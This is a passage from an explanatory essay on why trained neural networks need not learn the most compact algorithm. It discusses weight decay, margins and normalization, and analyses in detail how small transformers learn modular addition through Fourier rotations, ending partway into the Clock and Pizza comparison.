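# Why trained neural networks need not learn the most efficient algorithm

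## What a network can represent and what training finds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The architecture fixes the form of the function, meaning the number and width of its layers and what each layer does to its input. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and they can carry out very different computations. For example, one setting may amount to a stored table of answers and another to a short arithmetic rule.

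For simple tasks, a person can work out weights that implement the rule. Such a hand-constructed network proves that the rule is representable, meaning that some setting of the architecture's weights computes it. The rule is also reachable if training from random weights finds it in practice, which has to be established separately. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) call these two properties expressivity and learnability in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. Their canonical example is parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. Transformers can represent parity but fail to learn it in practice.

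Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner reach one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, look for it in the architecture and the optimizer settings. The training data and the quantity that training minimizes can matter just as much. Telling these influences apart requires some knowledge of what happens inside a small network and what a training step does.

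### A small transformer in one pass

Current language models are transformers, but a very small transformer is enough to show the parts. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one on addition modulo 113. The model receives two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and must return the remainder of a + b after division by 113. Its input is a sequence of three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and it gives the answer at the position of the equals sign.

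Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the number's place and zeros everywhere else. This encoding doesn't indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6. Multiplying the vector by the embedding matrix picks out one column, so each token gets its own learned list of 128 numbers. The network then adds a second learned vector that marks the token's position.

The resulting vector is the start of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a running sum kept separately for each position. Every later layer takes a linear function of the stream as its input and adds its output back to the stream, so information stays there unless a later layer's output cancels it.

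Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 32 numbers long in this network. The head then takes the dot product of the query at the equals sign with the key at each position, giving three scores. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total, giving positive fractions that sum to 1. The head averages the values with these fractions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at the equals sign. Four heads do this in parallel, after which the last position can hold information about both a and b.

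Next comes the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the 128 numbers by a matrix to get 512, replaces the negative ones with zero (an operation called ReLU), multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 128, and adds the result to the stream. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream at the last position into 113 logits, one score per possible answer. In symbols, with $t_i$ for the one-hot token at position $i$ and $\rho_i$ for the position vector,

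$$x_i = W_E t_i + \rho_i, \qquad y = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\big(y_3 + W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 y_3)\big).$$

These matrices hold about 226,000 weights, leaving out small constant offsets. The training set is 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or roughly 3,800 examples. There are about sixty weights per example, so fitting the examples does little to determine the weights.

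### What a training step does

Training minimizes a single number, the loss. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, this is normally the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer after softmax turns its logits into probabilities. The loss depends on the margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of a wrong one. If all 112 wrong logits are equal and the margin is $m$, the loss is $\ln(1 + 112e^{-m})$, which is 0.56 at a margin of 5, about 0.005 at 10, and about 0.0000002 at 20. Because the loss never reaches zero, a network that already gets every training example right can still lower it by making its logits larger, often most easily by making its weights larger.

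Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing its slope with respect to every weight (the gradient) and moving each weight a little way downhill. The size of the move is the learning rate $\alpha$. In stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Weight decay adds a shrinkage to the same step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write it as

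$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla f_t(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_t$ for the loss on the current batch and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay. For plain gradient descent this equals training without decay on a loss with an added penalty, $\frac{\lambda'}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda' = \lambda/\alpha$. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda'\theta$, a step of size $\alpha$ subtracts $\alpha\lambda'\theta$, and that is $\lambda\theta$.

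Most small-transformer experiments use a different optimizer, Adam, or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction in the first few steps, it moves the weight by $\alpha m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Weights with large gradients and weights with small ones therefore move by similar amounts. If the loss includes a squared-weight penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same quantity, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. AdamW applies the decay separately, without this division. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) describes PyTorch's version, in which the decay multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient.

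Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, which under this convention multiplies each weight by 0.999 at each step. This decay is strong enough that a weight with no gradient halves every 693 steps and shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 steps. Their runs lasted 40,000 steps.

Describing weight decay as a preference for a small sum of squared weights is exact for plain gradient descent and a useful approximation for AdamW, the optimizer people mostly use. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no coefficient on the squared-weight penalty makes Adam take the same steps as AdamW. Adam's scaling factors change at every step, but if they stayed constant, AdamW would minimize the loss plus a penalty in which each squared weight counts in proportion to the typical size of its gradient.

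### Layer normalization

Many transformers also rescale activations on their way through the network, though the one that Nanda and colleagues trained does not. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation to speed up training. For a vector $z$ it is

$$\text{LN}(z) = \gamma \cdot \frac{z - \text{mean}(z)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(z) + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

with the mean and variance taken over the entries of the vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned for each entry, and $\epsilon$ again a small constant against division by zero. Take $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and ignore $\epsilon$. The vector (0, 0, 4, 4) has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so it becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). So does (0, 0, 40, 40). The pattern survives and the scale does not.

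RMSNorm, introduced by Zhang and Sennrich in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), skips layer normalization's subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square, which turns (0, 0, 4, 4) into roughly (0, 0, 1.41, 1.41). The two methods give the same result when the mean is already zero. Zhang and Sennrich found comparable results with 7% to 64% less running time and concluded that the benefit comes from the rescaling. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) questions whether centering is dispensable, because an unconstrained mean can make activations vary more from layer to layer.

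Normalization can make the function a network computes independent of the size of its weights. Ba and colleagues show that multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant leaves the output unchanged if normalization follows directly. Weight decay can then keep shrinking the matrix without changing the function, at least until the matrix is so small that $\epsilon$, the small constant in the normalization's denominator, matters. In a transformer, the normalized vector is often the residual stream, which is a sum of several matrices' outputs, so the function stays the same only if all those matrices are scaled by the same factor.

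Singh and colleagues chose layer normalization as an experimental probe, reasoning that it alters learning but not capacity. That is reasonable for their three-token inputs but does not hold for inputs of arbitrary length. Kövér and colleagues prove that when layer normalization's $\epsilon$ is bounded away from zero, their transformers cannot recognize any non-constant function of arbitrarily long bit strings with a fixed margin. The proof fails when $\epsilon$ is zero.

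### What "most efficient" can mean

Parameter count is the simplest measure. It is the number of weights a solution needs, or the number that are nonzero. Operation count is the number of multiplications and additions for one input. It can grow while parameter count stays fixed, because a transformer applies the same matrices at every position, so doubling the input length at least doubles the arithmetic. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the model, plus the number needed to write down the data given the model.

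Even in modular addition, a lookup table needs fewer operations than the arithmetic rule but is far longer. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 takes up about 87,000 bits and gives each answer in one lookup. The rule "add, then subtract 113 if the result exceeds 112" fits in a line of code but needs an addition, a comparison and sometimes a subtraction.

Weight decay penalizes a network's weight norm. This norm means little until the margin is fixed, because larger weights generally produce larger logits. Networks that compute the same function can also have different norms. For example, a ReLU neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes the same function as one with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, but the sum of squared weights is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) therefore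 uses a function's representation cost, which is the smallest norm of any network of a given depth that computes it, and shows that weight decay amounts to a penalty on that cost.

Parameter count has little bearing on this. *Feature Learning in $L_{2}$-regularized DNNs* (2022) points out that adding "dead" neurons, whose weights are all zero, changes neither the network's function nor the norm of its weights. In the modular-addition network, each dead neuron would add 256 weights to the count.

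Another measure is tolerance, which is how far the weights can move before the outputs go wrong. It is related to description length, because weights that survive coarse rounding need fewer digits. But weights with high tolerance need not have a small norm. Ba and colleagues note that where normalization cancels the scale of the weights, doubling a weight vector's length leaves the output unchanged but makes the vector harder to turn. A sideways push of 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees and a vector of length 2 by 2.9 degrees, so the longer vector is better by tolerance even though it is worse by norm.

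### Ten identical features

Suppose ten neurons all carry the same value x, and the next layer needs x. Any ten weights that sum to 1 will work. A person writing the network by hand would set one weight to 1 and the rest to zero, which gives a squared norm of 1. Setting all ten weights to 0.1 gives a squared norm of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The second norm is smaller because squaring penalizes large weights disproportionately: moving 0.1 from the weight of 1 to an idle neighbor lowers the first weight's square by 0.19 and raises the neighbor's by 0.01. Weight decay therefore favors the solution with ten times as many connections. *Recitation 3* (Colin, 2022), a set of course slides, gives the general rule that for identical features a squared penalty spreads the weight evenly, while a penalty on absolute values is the same however the weight is spread.

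| Measure | One weight of 1 | Ten weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 1 | 10 |
| Operations | 1 multiplication | 10 multiplications, 9 additions |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |
| Bits, at 16 per weight plus the location of a single one | 20 | 160 |
| Typical output error if each weight is off by an independent 10% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Output lost if one active connection fails | 100% | 10% |

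Some of these entries depend on conventions. "Write 0.1 everywhere" is also a short description, though ten trained weights that differ slightly would not compress as well. Noise of equal absolute size on all ten connections, including those at zero, causes the same error in both solutions.

The bigger limitation is that the example supplies the ten copies of x without counting any weights needed to make them. In a deeper network, weights also have to produce each copy, and the preference can reverse. Suppose each path from input to output passes through L weights in a row, so that its contribution is their product. The smallest squared norm that gives a contribution $a$ is $L a^{2/L}$, reached when all L weights are equal.

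| Weights in a row on each path | One path contributing 1 | Ten paths contributing 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 |

With one layer, weight decay spreads the work across paths. With two, the penalty is the same however identical paths share the work, and with three, weight decay concentrates the work on a single path. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) proves the same exponent, 2/L, for ReLU networks made of parallel subnetworks. For two layers, *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that weight decay acts like a penalty on absolute values, which tends to leave few neurons active when the neurons are not all alike. Weight decay therefore favors simple solutions in some networks and diffuse solutions in others, so predicting its effect on a particular network requires working out the penalty for that network.

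### Three reasons a compact solution may not be learned

The cases to come sort by why training ended somewhere other than the compact solution, and some of them have more than one cause.

Sometimes another solution scores better on the training objective than the efficient one. In the example with ten features and a single layer, the one-weight solution is representable and easy to find, but training with weight decay moves away from it because it has a larger penalty. Cross-entropy can have the same effect without weight decay, since a compact network with a small margin has a higher loss than a less compact one with a large margin. Where a hand-constructed network exists, this can be checked by computing its loss, including any penalty, and comparing it with the trained network's. If the hand-constructed network has the higher loss, a better optimizer will not help training find it.

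In other cases the compact solution scores well on the objective, or even best, but training does not reach it. *PathProx* (2022) reports that the best solutions to the weight decay objective are often sparse, and that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds them, while a different algorithm for the same objective tends to. For parity, Kövér and colleagues show that the weights that compute it fill a vanishingly small region, which random starting weights almost surely miss. Their theorem covers only the start of training, but they observe in experiments that training then stays away from the region.

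The order of updates can also matter. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer fails to learn some targets if one attention update is followed by training of the output layer, or if either layer is trained alone. According to the paper, which formal languages transformers can learn by gradient descent "remains wide open".

The route training takes can greatly affect the solution an image classifier learns. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained one architecture on the same photographs and varied the scale of the random starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate, every version exceeded 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training to 5,000 epochs (passes through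 the data) left the gap essentially unchanged. Adam cut it to 4.3 percentage points, and SGD with a higher learning rate and a squared-weight penalty cut it to 0.3. The experiment shows that networks can fit the training images almost perfectly and still learn different solutions, and that the optimizer's settings can determine which one they learn. It cannot show that training missed a compact solution, because nobody has a hand-written one for photographs to compare against.

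Finally, the training data may not favor the compact solution. If no sum in a training set requires a carry, adding each column of digits separately fits the data perfectly, and the full addition algorithm fits no better. More data of the same kind would not change this. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less obvious case, in which the task is to decide whether two points in a network of links are connected. A transformer of a given depth can solve this task exactly only up to a certain distance between points. Training examples beyond that distance push it toward a crude rule based on how many links each point has. When the researchers left those examples out, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

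## Modular addition: why small transformers learn rotations

A person adding a and b modulo 113 would probably add them normally and subtract 113 if the total exceeded 112. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on one-hot inputs, and it instead learned to turn each number into a few angles, add the angles, and compare the result with all 113 possible answers. Researchers understand this algorithm in unusual detail, and its alternatives are simple enough to write down and score.

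### The rotation algorithm

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each step is 1/113 of a turn, and adding b to a means moving b steps on from a. For a = 100 and b = 50, the total is 150 steps, or one full turn plus 37 steps, which gives the correct answer, 37. Because a full turn ends where it began, the algorithm doesn't need to compare the total with 113 or subtract anything.

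This also works if adding 1 moves k steps around the circle instead of one, where k, the frequency, is any whole number from 1 to 56. Because 113 is prime, the numbers still occupy 113 different points, but in a different order. The number a is at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Values of k from 57 to 112 give the same circles in the opposite direction.

The network carries this out in three steps. First, the embedding matrix supplies $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and the same for $b$, at a handful of frequencies $w_k$. The network looks these values up rather than computing them. Because the input is one-hot, the embedding is a table that can hold any 113 values, and training fills it with sines and cosines.

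Next, the attention and MLP layers combine the two angles into one. With θ for the angle of a and φ for the angle of b, they use the school identities

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi, \qquad \sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi.$$

Combining the rotations for a and b requires multiplying features. A transformer has no separate operation for this, but an attention head can do it because it multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the inputs. In this network, the attention weight that each head puts on a is close to 0.5 plus a single-frequency wave in a, minus the same wave in b. Two of the four heads form products this way. The waves in the other two have opposite signs and cancel, so together those heads only make the embeddings larger.

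The MLP can also compute products. ReLU bends at zero, so its output has a component that behaves like a square, and the square of x + y contains the product 2xy. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using networks with one hidden layer and no attention, trained on addition modulo 23. After training, they replaced ReLU with other functions. With $x^2$ or $|x|$, the networks still got every answer right. With $x$ or $x^3$, which have no square-like component, accuracy fell to about 4%, chance level for 23 possible answers. Some transformers combine the angles in other ways, known as the Clock and the Pizza.

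Finally, the output matrices compute a score for each candidate answer c:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

Each cosine expands into $\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$. The factors containing $c$ alone are constants, so the network can store them as weights, which makes this step linear. At the right answer, every cosine equals 1. At other answers, the cosines take different values and partly cancel.

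### The evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns using a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. A list of random numbers would contain all 56 frequencies in similar amounts. The embedding matrix contained significant amounts of only six, and later layers used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding gives a single map from neurons to logits. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this map with an error under 0.55% of its size. Sines and cosines of $w_k(a+b)$ explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations along these directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

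A good fit could still miss what the network relies on, so the researchers also replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss again.

| Change to the trained network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Replace the logits with a fitted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
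| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Assigning every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. The improvements in the middle rows are stronger evidence than the good fits, because deleting the parts that the formula leaves out would raise the loss if those parts were useful.

The same analysis worked on four more networks trained from different random weights. Each used three or four frequencies, which varied from network to network. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Every network in the study that was trained with weight decay and learned to generalize used some version of the algorithm, including two-layer networks and networks trained on other moduli.

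### The lookup table and the scalar

A lookup table would store all 12,769 answers. The most direct way to build one uses a separate hidden neuron for each pair, but this network has only 512. Training only requires a table for the 3,800 or so pairs in the training set, and the network memorizes those early on, well before it gets new pairs right. Such a table wouldn't cover the other 70% of pairs, whereas the rotation algorithm handles every pair with the same weights.

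Ordinary addition is a more serious competitor, because it's both general and tiny. The calculation that follows is an illustration worked out from the architecture, not a published result. Let the embedding of each number be the number itself. A head that attends equally to all positions then delivers a fixed fraction of x = a + b, which the output matrix can scale back up. Two ReLU neurons handle the overflow:

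$$s = x - 113\,\big[\text{ReLU}(x-112) - \text{ReLU}(x-113)\big].$$

The bracket is 0 for totals up to 112 and 1 for larger totals, so s is the correct answer, stored as a single number (a scalar).

The network must still turn s into 113 logits, and its last layer is linear, so each logit must be a straight line in s. It can use $2sc - c^2$ as the logit for c. This equals $s^2 - (s-c)^2$, and $s^2$ is the same for every c, so the logit is highest when c = s. The whole network needs about 350 nonzero weights out of the roughly 226,000 available.

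The scalar network gets every pair right, but its loss is high. The logits for the two neighboring answers are only 1 below the logit for the right answer, so softmax gives the right answer a probability of about 56%, and the loss is about 0.57. The trained network's loss is more than two million times smaller, and the scalar network would have to multiply its logits by 16 to match it. Its readout weights are already large, since $c^2$ reaches 12,544. Measuring all numbers from the middle of the range cuts the largest weight to 3,136, but multiplying by 16 then raises it to about 50,000.

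Moving some of this scale into earlier layers wouldn't solve the problem, because the logits themselves have to be large. At equal loss, the scalar network's logits vary about 3,500 times as much as those of a sum of five cosines. The scalar network's scores fall with the square of the distance from the correct answer, so when the nearest wrong answer scores 1 below the correct one, the farthest scores 12,544 below. Most of that range does little to reduce the loss, which depends almost entirely on the nearest wrong answer. With five cosines of equal strength, every wrong answer scores between 2.4 and 8.8 below the correct one.

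The scalar network therefore uses far fewer weights than the learned one, but it does much worse on the quantity that training minimizes.

### Why several frequencies appear when one would do

In exact arithmetic, a single frequency is enough, because the cosine of $w_k(a+b-c)$ reaches 1 only at the right answer, which therefore always has the highest logit. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves something similar for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If its neurons have random phases (starting points of their waves) and any nonzero frequencies, even if they are all the same, the probability that the network predicts correctly approaches 1 as it gets wider.

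The margin is again the problem. With one frequency, the two closest wrong answers score only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, below the right one. Choosing a different frequency k doesn't help, because it only changes which wrong answers come closest. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the right one, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn.

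A second frequency can separate answers that the first leaves close together. Nanda and colleagues work through this case. Eight steps from the right answer, the cosine at frequency 14 is 0.998 but the cosine at frequency 35 is −0.990, so their sum is near zero. Sixteen steps away, both are still high (0.994 and 0.961), and frequency 52 brings the sum down with a cosine of −0.65. (The paper prints −0.56 for this value.)

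With all five frequencies at equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 steps away, scores 2.59. This gap of 2.41 is roughly 1,560 times the gap with a single frequency. The numbers next to the right answer, which a single frequency of 1 barely separates from it, now score almost 7 lower.

The transformers used only a few of the 56 frequencies, although by this reasoning more should always be better and all 56 should be best. The average gap over all wrong answers depends only on the total strength of the cosines, so the smallest gap is largest when all the gaps are equal, which happens when every frequency has the same strength.

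The total of the squared weights may explain this. In the example with ten identical features, producing a contribution of size $a$ through a chain of $L$ weights required a total of at least $L a^{2/L}$, so with longer chains, relying on fewer features required a smaller total. The table below applies that rule to rotations, using sets of frequencies that appeared in the transformer experiments. It scales each set until the loss is 0.00000024, then adds up the squared weights as if one chain produced each cosine. These figures are again illustrative.

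| Frequencies, at equal strength | Gap when each has strength 1 | Squared weights, 2 in a row | 3 in a row | 6 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0015 | 20,600 | 1,420 | 131 |
| 38, 41 | 0.15 | 420 | 133 | 57 |
| 14, 15, 26 | 0.54 | 178 | 86 | 56 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 | 68 | 54 | 57 |
| All 56 | 56.5 | 40 | 84 | 238 |

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each path from input to output crosses two weight matrices, and the full set of frequencies has the smallest weight-decay penalty. In the transformer, the path from a number to a logit crosses six matrices: the embedding, two in attention, two in the MLP and the unembedding. With six matrices, the penalty is nearly the same for sets of two, three and five frequencies, and larger for a single frequency or the full set. Most of the weight-decay runs that Nanda and colleagues list used three to five frequencies, and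 one used two.

The match is suggestive, but the model behind it is crude. Real networks share weights between frequencies, use several neurons for each and give them unequal strengths. In the run with two frequencies, the cosines explain only 64% of the variance in the logits, so something else also contributed to the logits.

### Margin maximization

A theorem makes part of this argument exact. Call a network homogeneous of degree ν if multiplying all its weights by $c > 0$ multiplies its logits by $c^\nu$. Its normalized margin is the smallest margin on any training example after rescaling the weights to norm 1. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) starts from a result by Wei and colleagues (2019). Suppose a homogeneous network minimizes cross-entropy plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^r$, and some setting of the weights classifies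 every training example correctly. Then, as λ approaches zero, the network's normalized margin approaches the largest possible value.

A weak penalty lets the weights grow, and once the margins are large, the smallest margin dominates the loss. At norm $N$, this margin is $N^\nu$ times the normalized margin, so the weights with the largest normalized margin reach any given low loss at the smallest norm.

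For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer that square each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has a weight $u_a$ for each first number a, $v_b$ for each second number b and $w_c$ for each answer c, and it adds $(u_a + v_b)^2 w_c$ to the logit of c. The theorem assumes that the network has no biases, trains on all $p^2$ pairs and has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113. It also assumes the unusual $L_{2,3}$ norm, which is calculated by cubing the ordinary norm of each neuron's weights, adding the cubes and taking the cube root.

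Under these assumptions, the largest normalized margin is

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{p^{1/2}(p-1)},$$

and every network that attains it has two properties. Each neuron's weights are cosine waves at one frequency, with the phases of u and v adding up to the phase of w. And every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The first property holds because splitting a neuron between frequencies reduces its contribution to the margin. Averaged over all inputs and wrong answers, that contribution is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. The limit on the norm caps the sum of the squared strengths. Splitting a neuron evenly between two frequencies therefore divides each strength by √2 and each product by 2√2, so the two products add up to only about 71% of what a single frequency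 would give.

The second property depends on the norm. In this network a neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, and the $L_{2,3}$ norm also adds up cubes, so dividing the work among more neurons doesn't increase the norm. The best network can then use every frequency to equalize the gaps. Under the ordinary sum of squares, the column of the table with three weights in a row would apply, where five frequencies need a smaller sum than 56. The choice of norm therefore determines whether the theorem predicts a few frequencies or all of them.

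In experiments with this norm, training approached the predicted margin and produced neurons with almost exactly one frequency. A ReLU network trained modulo 71 with an ordinary squared-weight penalty had about 90% of the power at one frequency in most of its neurons, so the result carries over approximately. The theorem does not cover the transformer, because softmax attention is not homogeneous and the transformer trains on only 30% of the pairs, with substantial weight decay. It is still good evidence that the transformer's rotations have a large margin for their norm, but it cannot predict how many frequencies the transformer uses.

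The width requirement also matters. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with just one neuron need not give that neuron a single frequency. Training on this task therefore does not by itself guarantee the clean pattern found in wide networks.

### How training selects the frequencies

Margin maximization describes where training should end up if it succeeds completely. It gives no reason why one run used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and another used 40, 44 and 53. He and colleagues trace this to the random starting weights. At first, every neuron contains a little of every frequency. Let α be the strength of one frequency in the neuron's incoming weights, β its strength in the outgoing weights, and D the mismatch between their phases. While all weights are small, and with squared inputs in place of ReLU, training changes them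 at the rates

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2 \cos D,$$

and D moves toward zero. The growth rates contain no terms from other frequencies. They do increase with α and β, so a frequency that starts slightly stronger, or with a smaller mismatch, grows faster and pulls further ahead until it dominates the neuron.

He and colleagues also show that reducing the loss at this stage amounts to increasing the average margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the mean of all logits. For a sum of cosines, this margin equals their total strength, regardless of which frequencies are present. The early gradient therefore doesn't favor any particular frequency or number of frequencies, and the starting weights determine both. The proofs cover small starting weights and training on every pair, but the researchers observed the same pattern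 in ReLU networks. When part of the data was held out, weight decay later removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron.

If each neuron settles on its own frequency, a wide enough network should end up with all of them. He and colleagues found this with 512 neurons modulo 23, where all 11 frequencies appeared. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise reports nearly equal numbers of neurons at each frequency after training on all pairs. These results agree with the column of the table for two weights in a row, so they cannot show whether the starting weights or the penalty is responsible. They do rule out that modular addition by itself leads to a small set of frequencies. Among networks with the same number of neurons, He and colleagues found that those using every frequency had the largest gap between right and wrong answers.

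*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) studied networks that keep only some of their frequencies, and found that frequencies with large initial strength or gradients were more likely to survive. It also varied the initial strength of one frequency directly, which tests the effect of strength better than comparing runs after the fact.

The training procedure can also change how many frequencies a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a network trained modulo 31 with a modified learning rule spread its reliance over more frequencies than a reference network. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. With 20% of neurons off, the networks used eight or nine frequencies but were less accurate. When they penalized the absolute values of the weights instead, no network learned the general solution. They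 guess that dropout and weight decay both lead a network to spread its computation out, while the absolute penalty pushes it toward using few neurons. The comparison is imperfect because they applied the absolute penalty through Adam's rescaled gradients and the weight decay separately.

### Whether the one-hot inputs explain the algorithm

*Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition modulo* argues that the Fourier basis is the natural one for this task, and that the learned algorithm looks strange only to someone who imagines the network receiving the numbers a and b themselves. The network receives two lists, one with a single 1 at position a and the other with a single 1 at position b. It has to produce a third list with its 1 at position a + b, counted around the circle. This operation is called convolution. The Fourier transform turns every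 convolution into separate multiplications, one for each frequency, and is essentially the only change of coordinates that does so. Multiplying two components at the same frequency adds their angles.

The argument is right about what the network receives, and this makes it much less surprising that the network learns rotations. A one-hot input doesn't favor the scalar solution, since the embedding has to learn the order of the numbers from scratch whether it puts them on a line or on a circle. But the input doesn't rule out the scalar solution either, because an embedding that assigns the value a to token a is as easy to represent as one that assigns it a cosine.

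Morwani and colleagues construct a network with the same one-hot inputs and squared activation that adds every pair correctly, although its weights are not concentrated on particular frequencies. Its normalized margin is lower than that of the rotation networks. The inputs and the task therefore allow both kinds of solution, and the margin is needed to distinguish them.

The encoding of the inputs influences which frequencies a network learns and when. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) trained a network on addition modulo 20, with each number encoded as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern. The pattern combined waves at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them one after another, strongest first. But a one-hot vector contains every frequency in equal strength, so it cannot explain why one transformer learned frequency 14 and another learned 40, or why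 each learned only a few.

An exact convolution would also need all 56 frequencies to put a single 1 in the right place. Using only five blurs the result, and if they have equal strength, the second-highest peak is 52% as tall as the highest. The network can still answer correctly because softmax gives most of the probability to the highest output when it is clearly above the rest.

Training a network on ordinary addition, with no wraparound, would test the objection further. Ordinary addition is also a convolution on one-hot inputs, so the argument predicts Fourier features there too. If the network instead represented numbers as points on a line, the circular structure of modular addition would have to be part of the explanation.

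## Modular addition: how far the architecture changes the algorithm

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses attention to multiply waves in *a* by waves in *b*. A network whose attention can't depend on its inputs has to combine the two angles in some other way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues kept the task and data fixed and varied how much attention could depend on the inputs. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 pairs.

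A setting called the attention rate controls the mixture of learned and constant attention. At a rate of 1, the network has ordinary learned attention. At 0, every attention weight equals 1, so each head adds up the values at the two positions. Networks at both extremes solved the task and placed the numbers on circles, but their later computations differed.

### Multiplying or averaging

Zhong and colleagues call the rotation algorithm, which multiplies the coordinates of the two points, the Clock. Their name for the alternative is the Pizza, which averages the two points. With θ for the angle of a and φ for the angle of b, the midpoint has the coordinates

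$$\frac{\cos\theta+\cos\varphi}{2} = \cos\frac{\theta-\varphi}{2}\,\cos\frac{\theta+\varphi}{2}, \qquad \frac{\sin\theta+\sin\varphi}{2} = \cos\frac{\theta-\varphi}{2}\,\sin\frac{\theta+\varphi}{2}.$$

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle. The midpoint gives only half the summed angle, and it can fall on either side of the center. Doubling its angle gives the full summed angle in either case, because opposite directions become the same direction when doubled.

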